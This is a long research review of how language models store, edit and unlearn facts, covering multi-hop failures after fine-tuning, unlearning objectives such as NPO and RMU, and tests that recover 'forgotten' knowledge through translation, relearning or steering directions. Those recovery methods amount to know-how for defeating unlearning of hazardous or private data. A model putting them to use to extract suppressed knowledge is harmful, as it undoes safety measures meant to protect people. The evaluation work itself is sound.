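Old knowledge cannot explain a broken chain of facts when those facts are new to the model. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts that were almost all new to them. For example, they taught a model that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.

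The models could state 97 to 100 percent of the new facts but correctly answered only 5 to 18 percent of the chained questions. Dai and colleagues then copied the vectors of the entity named in the question from one layer to another within the same prompt. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18 and 54 percent. In Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from 11.4 to 54.2 percent. Copying vectors from an unrelated fact raised it only to 18.4 percent, so disturbing the network does not explain most of the gain.

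This is good evidence that layers matter, since the researchers only moved information that was already in the model. But running out of layers isn't the whole explanation. The most useful vectors came from both early and late layers, and they worked when inserted in the middle. If lateness were the only obstacle, moving early vectors forward past several layers should not have helped.

Dai and colleagues trace the mismatch to training. Once a model can state a fact, its training loss is close to zero, so further training does little to make the fact available in the middle layers, where reasoning could use it. They added a second loss that pulls the entity's vector at the network's halfway point toward its vector at the three-quarter point. This nearly doubled accuracy on chained questions in two Qwen models and raised it by about 20 percent in two Llama models, without weakening recall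 of the facts themselves.

### Models with a memory that every step can read

Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, changed the architecture instead, training small models of four designs on an artificial world of 2,000 entities. One design was a standard network with 12 different layers, and another ran the same three layers four times. The other two were these same networks with an added shared memory that the model read three times per run. Niu calls the memory addressable because each fact has an identifiable place in it that an edit can change and later steps can read again.

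Niu edited the first fact in a chain and counted only cases where the model had answered the chained question correctly before the edit and the direct answer changed after it. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the chained answer changed to the correct new one, as a range over five training runs.

| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 0–3 | 71–96 |
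| Three layers, run four times | 4–30 | 78–92 |

Edits spread well when several steps read the same stored fact. The assembly explanation would predict this for a model that no longer keeps separate copies of a fact in different layers. In the looped model, a coarser memory with 13 compartments instead of 128 lowered the average only from 86 to 78 percent.

The standard network is a poor comparison, however, because it never learned to chain facts in new combinations. It may have memorized whole answers, which an edit to one step would not affect. The looped network without a memory did learn to chain facts, and it used its edited weights again on every pass, so an edit could not come too early, as an edit to one layer of an ordinary model can. Edits still rarely spread, so reusing the same layers is not enough. Niu did not search the looped network as thoroughly for places to edit, so a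 better edit might have spread further.

### An answer to say and an entity to use

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested whether the second step of a chain still works after fine-tuning. For example, if training changes someone's citizenship to Japan, the model should name Japan's head of state when asked for the head of state of that person's country. Japan is the bridge entity in this chain. After fine-tuning, each of three models answered 30 percent of such questions correctly, while the unedited models answered 51 to 54 percent of the same chains correctly with the original facts.

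Shi compared the vector at the end of the bridge phrase with the model's usual vectors for the old and new countries. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, near the top of the network, the vector was closer to the new country's in 23 percent of questions before fine-tuning and in only 38 percent afterward. The model had learned to output "Japan", but in most questions the next step still received a vector closer to the old country's.

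Replacing this one vector largely repaired the chain. Shi took the original model's vector for the new entity from a neutral sentence, "This is about Japan", and inserted it at the bridge phrase in a middle layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy from 21–28 percent, depending on the training method, to about 54 percent. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20 percent in any of the three models. The later layers could evidently still perform the second step, and the failure came from the input they received.

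A loss that pulls the bridge phrase's representation toward the new entity's usual vector raised accuracy to between 62 and 71 percent. Fine-tuning could already change every layer, so the improvement came from the different training target. Dai and colleagues' loss, which uses the model's own later layers as the target, did worse than plain fine-tuning in the same comparison. That loss may suit new facts better than replacements for old ones, because the later layers may still represent the old entity after an edit.

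In Shi's results, AlphaEdit, which changes early MLPs at the subject's name, worked better when the edited fact came first in the chain. Models edited this way correctly answered 46 to 53 percent of those questions, well above fine-tuned models. They answered only 2 to 12 percent when they had to infer the edited entity, as in the Burj Khalifa example. Fine-tuned models correctly answered 81 to 89 percent of the questions whose answer was the newly written object, including some where the edited entity had to be inferred.

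The timing problem would produce this contrast, since fine-tuning can put the new fact into late layers and AlphaEdit cannot. But fine-tuning preserved only 26 to 42 percent of the facts about other subjects with the same relation, while AlphaEdit preserved nearly all of them. As with the six copies of a ROME edit, some of fine-tuning's success may come from the model giving the new answer too readily. Testing a late-layer edit that leaves other subjects alone would distinguish the two explanations.

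## Questioning and retraining models after unlearning

Unlike locate-then-edit methods, most unlearning methods don't choose a layer and token position in advance. They continue training the model on examples of what it should forget and let training determine how the weights change. Researchers check the result by asking for the forgotten facts in new forms, or by briefly retraining the model to see whether the facts return.

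### Three common objectives

Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, tested three widely used objectives. Each needs a forget set, a list of questions x with the answers y that the model should no longer give. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It minimizes

log p(y | x)

averaged over the forget set, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer. The logarithm has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing the probability down long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can damage the whole model.

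Gradient difference adds a term that protects other knowledge:

log p(y | x) + α · (penalty on retained text)

The penalty can be the ordinary training loss on text the model should still know. In ShadowBench it is the divergence between the model's new and original predictions on such text.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) reduces the pressure as the answer becomes unlikely. If p₀ is the answer's original probability and p its current one, the loss is

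(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

This falls toward zero instead of minus infinity. With β = 0.1, the pressure to lower p is still 77 percent of its initial strength when the answer is 100 times less likely than before, but only 2 percent when it is 10²⁰ times less likely. Values that small can occur because p is the probability of the whole answer, not of a single token. Maharjan and Liu combined NPO with the same penalty on retained text.

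All three formulas depend on the network only through its output probabilities. Training may change any weight, from the token embeddings to the last layer, and no term favors changing one step of recall over another. A change that affects only questions like those in the forget set is enough to satisfy the formulas. The assembly explanation's second claim, that methods change only part of the process, therefore needs evidence for these methods, whereas it is true of ROME by design. RMU is different because it specifies a layer.

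### Questions without the name

To test for knowledge that direct questions miss, Maharjan and Liu wrote multiple-choice questions that describe a person without naming them. In one question, "the subject" founded the space company Blue Origin in 2000, and the correct answer is that the subject is the founder and former chief executive of Amazon. To connect the two facts, a model would normally have to identify Jeff Bezos.

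The researchers revised the questions twice to remove shortcuts. In the first version, a model could match "she" in the question to the only woman among the options. The second version replaced all pronouns and drew the wrong options from people within 25 years of the subject, which made dates less useful as clues. Phrases such as "Best Actress" still revealed gender, so in the third version all options describe people of the same gender. Removing these shortcuts lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on questions about well-known actors from 57 to 48 and then to 44 percent.

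Even unaltered models do worse on questions that leave out the person's name. On questions about well-known people in technology, Qwen scored 74 percent with the name and 62 percent without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 78 to 57 percent on little-known actors. A right answer after unlearning is therefore more informative than a wrong one, which the model might have given even before unlearning.

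Maharjan and Liu's main unlearning test targeted knowledge of Elon Musk in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. The forget set contained 300 questions and answers, all naming him. Of the indirect questions, they kept only those the original model had answered correctly by identifying him, so accuracy on them starts at 100 percent. The direct recall score in the table measures how much the model's free-text answers overlap with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other columns are percentages.

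| Model and method | Direct recall score | Indirect questions about Musk | Musk's name appears in the reasoning | Indirect questions about retained people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 0.311 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4 | 93.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen, gradient difference | 0.282 | 68.8 | 89.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.112 | 64.9 | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama, original | 0.288 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
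| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.099 | 38.9 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 0.104 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.130 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 36.5 |

After NPO, Qwen's direct recall score falls by almost two thirds, but the model still correctly answers 64.9 percent of the indirect questions, far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Some route from a description of Musk to other facts about him still works, but the result doesn't show which internal step unlearning left unchanged.

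Direct recall also fell for people the model should still know, from 0.272 to 0.102 on the same score. At a gentler setting, a single pass of NPO lowered the score on Musk to 0.100, but the correct answers remained almost as likely as before. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from a change in how the model words its answers. In the version that Maharjan and Liu selected, the correct answers did become much less likely, and more so for Musk than for others. On the indirect questions, accuracy fell by 35 points for Musk and 24 points for retained people, so only about 11 points of the loss are specific to him.

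Llama forgets Musk more thoroughly, but only as its general ability collapses. After gradient ascent, it answers fewer than half of the questions about people it was meant to remember. Its perplexity on general text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rises from 4.7 to 57.5.

Qwen's written reasoning suggests that the surviving route goes through Elon Musk's name. In more than 90 percent of cases after NPO, the model works out from the description that the subject is Musk, writes his name, and then looks for the option that fits him. To test whether writing the name matters, Maharjan and Liu took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and instructed it not to mention the name while reasoning. Accuracy fell to 63 percent. Part of this drop may come from the distraction of having to avoid the name, but it suggests that Qwen recalls facts from the name it has just written.

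If so, the model can still join the tokens of "Elon Musk", the same name that appeared throughout the forget set, and retrieve facts from them, at least in its own reasoning. This fits the explanation that training suppresses answers to a certain kind of question better than the explanation that unlearning blocks one name and misses another way of reaching the entity. The direct test requires free-text answers while the indirect one is multiple choice, so a cleaner comparison would use the same multiple-choice questions with and without the name.

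Maharjan and Liu also used NPO on Qwen for people from sports, entertainment and other parts of technology. Accuracy on indirect questions was 79 percent for a well-known tennis player but only 36.6 percent for a well-known actor. For little-known people, the model never wrote the forgotten name but still answered 60 to 90 percent of the questions correctly. The researchers infer that the model links one fact to another without identifying the person. Similarly, Hochman and colleagues found that models often recall facts without a state from which they can write the name. However, the model may link two facts about an obscure engineer simply because they share a subject area.

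### Aliases and chained questions

A question can replace the usual name with an alias, a description or a blank. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) proposes testing these separately. Aliases matter most for judging whether name assembly explains the limits of unlearning.

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, provide a broad comparison with six unlearning methods and three models. They measure forgetting as the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

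forgetting = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

If unlearning mainly blocked one name, forgetting should be consistently weaker for questions that use an alias. It was weaker in 11 of the 18 combinations of method and model, but stronger in the other 7. With NPO on Llama 3.1 8B, forgetting was 71.9 percent on direct questions and 59.9 percent on alias questions. With RMU on the same model, the figures were 22.0 and 81.6 percent. Alias questions also require the model to connect two names, so damage to its reasoning can look like forgetting.

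Results on chained questions were equally mixed. One example is the question of which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship in, which doesn't mention France. Forgetting was weaker on chained questions than on direct ones in 10 of the 18 combinations. The form of a question affects what a model still outputs, but no single form reliably recovers the fact.

### Other languages, scripts and wordings

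Translation changes nearly all the tokens of a question while preserving its meaning. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, taught models a set of mostly invented facts in one language and made them forget the facts in the same language. They then tested the models in up to 173 other combinations of language and script. For each fact, they compared the likelihood of the correct answer with that in a model that had never learned it:

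access left = (p after unlearning − p never trained) / (p before unlearning − p never trained)

They stopped each unlearning run once it had removed about 95 percent of the access in the training language, so that all methods started from the same point. The table gives the average percentage of access removed and, in the last column, the percentage left in the language where unlearning worked worst. SimNPO is a variant of NPO.

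| Method | Same language | Question translated | Question and answer translated | Left in worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 49.2 |
| Gradient difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

(Values above 100 mean that the answer became less likely than in a model that had never learned the fact.)

Translating only the question hardly weakened the forgetting. Translating the answer as well exposed much more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in models trained with SimNPO and RMU. If unlearning failed mainly because the input tokens were new, translating the question alone should have exposed most of that knowledge. For SimNPO, this suggests that training suppressed particular answer words. RMU does not train on answers, so the larger gap between its two results needs another explanation. Names also keep their spelling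 in many translations, so this is a weak test of how the model joins their tokens.

Changing the script is a stronger test because it also replaces the name's tokens. Skow and colleagues trained models to forget facts using Hindi questions written in Latin letters. The answers were always in Devanagari. For a question about an invented author's genre, the likelihood of the correct answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was in Latin letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. Across 16 training runs with SimNPO and RMU, suppression was consistently stronger when the test questions were in the same script as the questions used for unlearning.

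The words are the same here and the model knew the fact in both scripts, so the difference comes from the tokens. This resembles Baser and colleagues' result on alternative token splits. But both experiments change the whole question, and the model may have learned to suppress answers to questions that look a certain way. Changing only the name's script would distinguish this from an effect of the name's tokens.

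Small changes in English wording also matter. After unlearning, the likelihood of one author's name was 0.827 for a question that began "Tell me the full name of" and 0.621 for one that began "What is the full name of". Among paraphrase types, those that changed a modal verb left the correct answer most likely after unlearning. But their win rate against the alternatives had fallen from 77.7 to 67.6 percent, so unlearning does not seem to miss them in particular. Win rates rose by about four percentage points for paraphrases that rearranged clauses or turned a question into a request.

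Unlearning facts in more languages makes models reveal them less often but makes more answers unreadable. When models that had learned facts in six languages unlearned them only in English, 55.3 percent of their answers revealed the full fact. Unlearning in all six lowered this to 13.7 percent, but the share of unreadable answers rose from 3.1 to 16.9 percent.

### How the model first learned the fact

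The wording of the original training text also affects how well unlearning works. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) fine-tuned three models on facts about invented people. One version of the training text stated each fact once, and another gave three paraphrases. The researchers then applied gradient ascent or the task-vector method, which trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set and subtracts the resulting weight changes.

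They measured how quickly the model lost the target facts compared with the facts it should keep. By their count, unlearning worked as well or better after training on paraphrases in 44 of 48 comparisons, tested with wordings the model had not seen, though most of the gains were small. This is surprising because learning several wordings could have given the model several ways of recalling a fact and made it harder to remove. Perhaps paraphrases lead a model to store the fact in a more unified way, so that one change affects its answers to more questions about it.

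Facts were harder to remove selectively when a passage combined several about the same person. When the researchers tried to remove some of these facts and keep the rest, both usually disappeared at about the same rate. Scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.61 on their normalized scale, where 0.5 means no selectivity and higher is better. The scores rose by 0.02 to 0.13 when the researchers targeted everything about 12 people instead of scattered facts about many, and by 0.09 to 0.14 when they wrote each fact as a separate sentence within the passage.

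The facts and the names were the same in the last comparison, so the difference can't come from how many tokens a name has or where the tokenizer splits it. It fits better with entanglement, the idea that facts the model learned from the same sentences share more of its weights. But the comparison used small sets of facts added by fine-tuning, and knowledge from the original training may behave differently.

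### Relearning tests

New questions can only find routes that researchers think to try. A relearning test doesn't require them to guess the right question. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning had truly removed the date, the final weights would not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y would be zero:

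I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they estimated it by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing the others. They used, among others, the years of major 20th-century events. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

recovery rate = accuracy of unlearned model / accuracy of original model

For knowledge from the original training of Llama 3 8B, the rate was at least 88 percent with RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. This held for versions that had lost no more than 5 percent of their accuracy on retained knowledge. The model must therefore have kept most of the answers.

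For random birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, the recovery rate was still high with RMU but below 35 percent with the other two methods, little more than guessing would give. Tests that use only facts added by fine-tuning, as many benchmarks do, can therefore make unlearning look more effective than it would be on ordinary knowledge.

Deeb and Roger also tested a model in which they knew where the knowledge was stored. They taught it birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by training only the upper half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 percent, although the lower layers still held them. Retraining on some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83 percent. The experiment shows that suppression in later layers can hide knowledge in earlier ones and that the retraining test can detect this, but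 not that ordinary unlearning divides the layers this way.

Retraining gives weaker evidence when it fails to recover the knowledge than when it succeeds. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, restoring some facts might not restore the rest. General damage to a model can also look like successful removal. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were meant to have unlearned hazardous knowledge. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, while models whose general behavior had collapsed regained little. Evaluations should therefore test unrelated abilities as well as relearning.

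### What the retraining text contains

Researchers also retrain on the forget set itself. This test is easier to run, but the model can learn the answers again, so a high score is weaker evidence of what remained after unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* provides a useful control, a model that was never trained on the forget set.

The 2026 paper reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the facts, and that its method slowed the recovery but still fell short of the control.

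Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) retrained models mainly on the forget set in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They gave the open model Yi-6B 100 successive requests to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. Unlearning by gradient ascent reduced its accuracy on this material from 78.9 to 9.1 percent, and retraining raised it to 80.0 percent. Accuracy on retained material fell from 65.5 to 6.2 percent, then returned to 65.0 percent after retraining.

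The second recovery is more revealing because the retraining text did not include the retained material. Unlearning had disrupted the model's output without destroying the general abilities behind it. We can learn little about particular facts from the first recovery, because predicting abstracts and code depends heavily on these general abilities. With more aggressive unlearning, accuracy on both kinds of material fell to zero, and retraining restored only about 2 percent.

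Xu and colleagues describe one case of seemingly irreversible forgetting without a general collapse. The method changed only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy on the forgotten material to 27.8 percent and accuracy on retained material by 14 points. Retraining on unrelated text then raised accuracy on the forgotten material only to 31.5 percent. In their main experiments, however, retraining on even a tenth of the forget set restored performance, so the small recovery in this case may be due as much to a weaker test as to a better method.

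Retraining on unrelated text is sometimes enough, however. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that it almost completely restored performance after two unlearning methods, one of them RMU. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, investigated which features of the text matter. They made Llama-2-7b forget ten invented authors, then tested whether retraining let it give their full names again. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and included their names. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same format as the test.

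The second set restored the forgotten names more effectively with all three unlearning methods. At one stage of gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, while name questions about other people restored the names after a few training steps. This suggests that unlearning had suppressed a kind of answer, and that training on the same kind of question lifted the suppression. If unlearning had broken the model's path to the entity, training with that entity's own name should have helped more. However, the result concerns names the model has to produce, and producing a name may involve different steps from reading one and recalling facts about it.

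Yoon and colleagues reduced the recovery by paraphrasing the forget set into varied sentence structures before unlearning. This also made forgetting faster and did less damage to other abilities. They changed only the training questions, not the objective, so the result supports the view that a narrow forget set lets training succeed with a narrow change to the model.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* proposes that retraining works so quickly because existing unlearning methods mostly change the dominant directions, those in which hidden states vary most. Retraining easily reverses these changes, but changes in the minor directions, where hidden states vary less, are more resistant. A method that concentrates on the minor directions lost much less of its effect under retraining. This explanation does not involve names or their tokens, so it would apply equally to an entity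 with a single-token name.

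## Looking inside models after unlearning

Rapid relearning suggests that knowledge survives unlearning, but it does not show which parts of the model unlearning changed. To find out, researchers ask a model the same questions before and after unlearning and compare its hidden states layer by layer.

### Where hidden states change

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about 200 invented authors, then made them forget 1 percent of the authors. The main unlearning method trained the models to prefer a refusal such as "I'm not familiar with that topic" to the correct answer. For each question, the researchers compared the vectors at the last token of the prompt, using cosine similarity:

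cos(h, h′) = h · h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

Here h is the vector before unlearning and h′ is the vector after. In Qwen, their similarity stayed very high for about the first two-thirds of the layers and then fell sharply. This happened in English, German, Russian and Turkish, while Chinese showed a somewhat larger change in earlier layers. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly changes how late layers turn knowledge into an answer.

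Two vectors can have high cosine similarity and still differ in an important way. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, although their second components have opposite signs. Hidden states in language models often share large components, like the 10 here, so even the hidden states for unrelated questions have high similarity. Xiang and colleagues therefore rely on trends across layers rather than absolute values. They also caution that similar vectors don't necessarily mean that the model retrieves the same fact.

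The similarity curve is also compatible with an early change at the author's name, because the vectors were compared at the last token of the prompt. *Relation Before Entity* found that in Llama-3-8B, the entity does not control the final position until layer 20 of 32. If unlearning had removed facts from the vector at the name in an early layer, the last token would show little change until the layers where attention normally copies those facts, which is about where the similarity falls. Comparing vectors at the last subject token would help distinguish the two possibilities.

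A second experiment gives better evidence that the facts survived. The researchers made another copy of the model forget different authors, then measured how its hidden states changed on English questions about those authors. They averaged the changes to get one direction per layer. They then subtracted these directions from the first unlearned model's hidden states as it answered questions about the authors it had been made to forget. This restored about 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma, without retraining. Subtracting random directions restored much less.

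The direction came from questions about other people, so it could not have supplied the missing answers. It worked in all five languages, though to different degrees. The result fits a general suppression of answers better than damage mainly to the assembly of particular names, because a change measured on other names should not have repaired that damage. But the researchers tuned the intervention's strength on the forgotten questions themselves, so the recovery rates are best-case figures for someone trying to extract the answers.

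Xiang and colleagues also found that unlearning did not return the model's hidden states to what they were before it learned about any of the authors. The two sets of vectors were clearly separate from the earliest layers. This is weak evidence of incomplete forgetting, because the unlearned model should still know the other 99 percent of the authors. A model trained only on that 99 percent would be a better comparison.

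### Nineteen methods on private data

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 unlearning methods on personal details from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the emails and on news articles, then applied each method to 20 percent of the details. They asked each unlearned model for those details directly, then asked again after fine-tuning it on 50 examples. The table gives the percentage of targeted details that the model produced, and a score for its answers to questions about news it should still know.

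| Model | Direct question | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5 | 60.6 | 27.4 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02 | 13.1 | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5 | 54.3 | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5 | 56.8 | 23.8 |
| Training to refuse | 0.0 | 66.0 | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 18.3 | 8.4 |

For 15 of the 19 methods, the gap between the two tests was more than 50 percentage points, which Chen and colleagues interpret as shallow forgetting. But the gap makes the forgetting look shallower than it was, because there was already a gap of 46 points before unlearning. Direct questions evidently draw out only part of the information stored in the model. In five of the 15 cases, direct recall after unlearning was 12 to 17 percent, about the same as before, so these methods did not appear to work even when tested with direct questions.

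The other ten methods appeared to work, but fine-tuning still restored far more than the 13.1 percent produced by the model that had never seen the emails. Among the methods in the table, only RMU came close to that figure, and it badly damaged the model's answers about the news. The comparison is not perfectly even, because some models received three passes over the 50 examples and others received ten.

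The methods also suppressed details about people who were not in the unlearning data. After gradient ascent, for example, the model produced 0.49 percent of the targeted details and 0.43 percent of the untargeted ones. A method that blocked each targeted name individually would not have this effect. Most of the questions had the same form, "Tell me the email address of" followed by a name, so training could suppress the answers to all of them at once.

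To compare layers, Chen and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole sets of vectors instead of one pair at a time. In its common linear form, it is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the vectors from the two models, one row per input, after subtracting each column's average. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 1 means the inputs are arranged the same way relative to one another. CKA doesn't change if all the vectors rotate together or shift by the same amount, so it could miss a uniform shift like the one Xiang and colleagues reversed.

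With NPO, CKA stayed above 0.98 until it fell sharply at layer 24 of 28. This agrees with the late changes in the multilingual study and with Xie and colleagues' finding that late attention heads help bring back unlearned answers. RMU changed the model most, lowering CKA to 0.83 at layer 20. But the researchers had applied RMU's loss at layer 20 and updated only that layer and those above it, so the location of the change reflects their settings.

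### Unlearning at other depths

If knowledge survives in layers that unlearning doesn't change, applying unlearning to more layers should remove more of it. Chen and colleagues tested this with a method that pulls hidden states toward those of the base model, from a chosen layer up to the output. Fine-tuning recovered 49.1 percent of the targeted details when they started at layer 24, but only 34.1 percent when they started at layer 20. The news score stayed at 27.7. So far, these results are what we would expect if the assembly explanation were correct.

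Starting at layer 16 raised recovery to 47.8 percent, even though it covers the same layers and four more and so should have lowered recovery further. The hidden states changed at first, but in later layers they moved back toward those of the model before unlearning. Covering more layers is evidently not enough if the change doesn't last through them. The test compares only three starting points, and even with the best one, recovery stays well above the 13.1 percent of the model that never saw the emails.

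Another possible remedy is to edit the early layers where causal tracing finds the strongest effects. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *KUDA* for whole topics, such as hazardous biology. They scored each layer by how much restoring its MLP output helped a model recover from a noisy prompt. Layers 3 to 6 scored highest, but changing them removed little of the targeted knowledge and severely damaged the model.

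The researchers' own method, also called KUDA, uses the scores less directly. It lists the ten highest-scoring layers in order of depth, starts from the middle of the list, and looks for four consecutive layers that are mostly on it. This method selected layers 6 to 9, which gave a much better balance between forgetting and general ability. Unlearning at layers 12 to 15 or 21 to 24 did not remove the knowledge effectively. The result is therefore evidence against choosing layers by their peak tracing score, but not against using early layers in general. Hase and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about edits to single facts.

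Fang and colleagues suggest that the first layers process general features that many tasks need. Joining tokens could be part of this processing, since Llama-2-7b joins split words at a similar depth, but the researchers did not test this.

KUDA changes only the second matrix in each selected MLP. If knowledge also survives in attention, changing some attention weights as well should improve forgetting. Fang and colleagues tried this in three models. The table shows percent accuracy on hazardous biology questions, where guessing gives 25, and on a broad test of general knowledge.

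| Model and weights changed | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before unlearning | 63.8 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, MLPs only | 29.9 | 57.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, MLPs and attention | 41.4 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before unlearning | 59.6 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLPs only | 29.2 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLPs and attention | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before unlearning | 74.2 | 73.0 |
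| Qwen3-8B, MLPs only | 28.4 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, MLPs and attention | 27.5 | 45.8 |

Changing attention as well improved forgetting by at most about one point, and it damaged general knowledge in every model. This shows that changing more components is not a simple remedy, but it doesn't show that attention stores none of the hazardous knowledge, because a model that has lost much of its general ability also does worse on biology questions. KUDA also resisted attempts to recover the knowledge with special prompts or by storing the weights at lower precision. Neither attack retrains the model, so these tests don't show whether retraining would restore the knowledge.

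### Shallow unlearning without names

Researchers can test whether shallow unlearning requires multi-token assembly by studying networks that never process names. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers trained to forget a whole class of pictures, such as airplanes. One method trains the network to give these pictures random labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 94.0 percent to zero.

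The researchers then froze the rest of the network and trained a new linear classifier on its last hidden features, using labeled pictures from all ten classes. It recognized the forgotten class, airplanes, with 92.5 percent accuracy. Much of this accuracy doesn't depend on leftover memory of airplanes, because features learned from other pictures also help distinguish them. A network trained from scratch without airplanes reached 77.4 percent on the same test.

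Without this control, the probe result would be misleading. For one forgotten class in CIFAR-100, the unlearned network scored 79.0 percent, but the retrained network scored 85.2 percent. The evidence of surviving knowledge is stronger for 20 forgotten classes in Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset, where the unlearned network scored 57.8 percent and the retrained one 30.4 percent. Probes of unlearned language models need a similar control, since a high score alone does not show that knowledge survived unlearning.

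Gao and colleagues also showed how little a network has to change to pass the usual tests. When they applied the random-label method only to the final classifier, accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class again fell to zero, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 93.4 percent. The features from earlier layers did not change. The classifier has a vector of weights for each class, which normally points in the same direction as the average features of that class. Unlearning turned the forgotten class's weights away from its features, so the network stopped choosing that label.

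To prevent this shortcut, the researchers kept each class's weights equal to its average features throughout unlearning. An existing method called UNSIR then removed much more information from the features. Accuracy on the linear test fell from 85.3 to 31.2 percent for the forgotten class and barely changed for the others. With random labels, however, the network still recognized the forgotten class 80.7 percent of the time, even without a new classifier. When information can't be hidden at the output, some methods can remove it from the features, but others hardly forget at all.

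*Hidden not Deleted* studies an even simpler network, with no sequence of tokens and, in its basic version, only one hidden layer. The network compresses the strengths of 16 attributes into four numbers and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained it to stop reporting one attribute, B, while keeping the part that forms the hidden layer fixed. They measured detection as the probability that the output for B is higher for an input with B than for one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

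After suppression, this score was 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, raised it to 0.815 on average across 100 networks. Suppression had pushed most of the output below the threshold where the network outputs zero, but the values before thresholding still depended on B. This part of the experiment kept the hidden layer fixed, which guaranteed that its information about B would survive. It therefore shows how an output can hide a feature, but not that training normally causes this.

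When the hidden layer could change as fast as the output, restoring the bias no longer helped (0.501). A linear probe's score for B also fell, from 0.867 to 0.511, although more flexible probes still detected traces. Training only the other 15 outputs could weaken B even with no penalty on B's own output. An objective that depends only on outputs can therefore weaken information deeper in a network. Whether it does so in a large language model probably depends on how long training lasts and which weights it changes.

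These networks show that shallow unlearning can arise without names, and in the simplest case without several hidden layers. Assembly could still play a part in language models, where unusual token splits or alternative computation paths could add to the problem.

### Entanglement

The smallest networks also show why suppression can be more attractive than erasure when attributes are entangled. *Hidden not Deleted* describes networks in which attributes A and B were made to share one line in the hidden layer, pointing in opposite directions. Removing that line to erase B also erased A, raising the error in reconstructing A from 0.020 to 0.046. Suppressing B at the output left A's error unchanged.

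The conflict is less severe if the directions overlap only partly. Let ρ be the cosine between A's direction and B's. Any linear edit that removes B completely and leaves A exactly as it was must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The factor is about 2.3 for a cosine of 0.9 and about 7.1 for a cosine of 0.99. If the cosine is 1 or −1, no such edit exists. The formula applies only to linear edits of the hidden vector, so it doesn't limit what full retraining could achieve. It shows why a method that must protect A could do less damage by hiding B at the output than by removing it from the hidden layer.

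Fang and colleagues saw a similar conflict in language models. They tested KUDA, an unlearning method that removes from each weight update the parts that would affect directions important for retained text. When they tightened this protection, the models kept more general knowledge but also more hazardous knowledge. This supports the indirect link between entanglement and incomplete removal.

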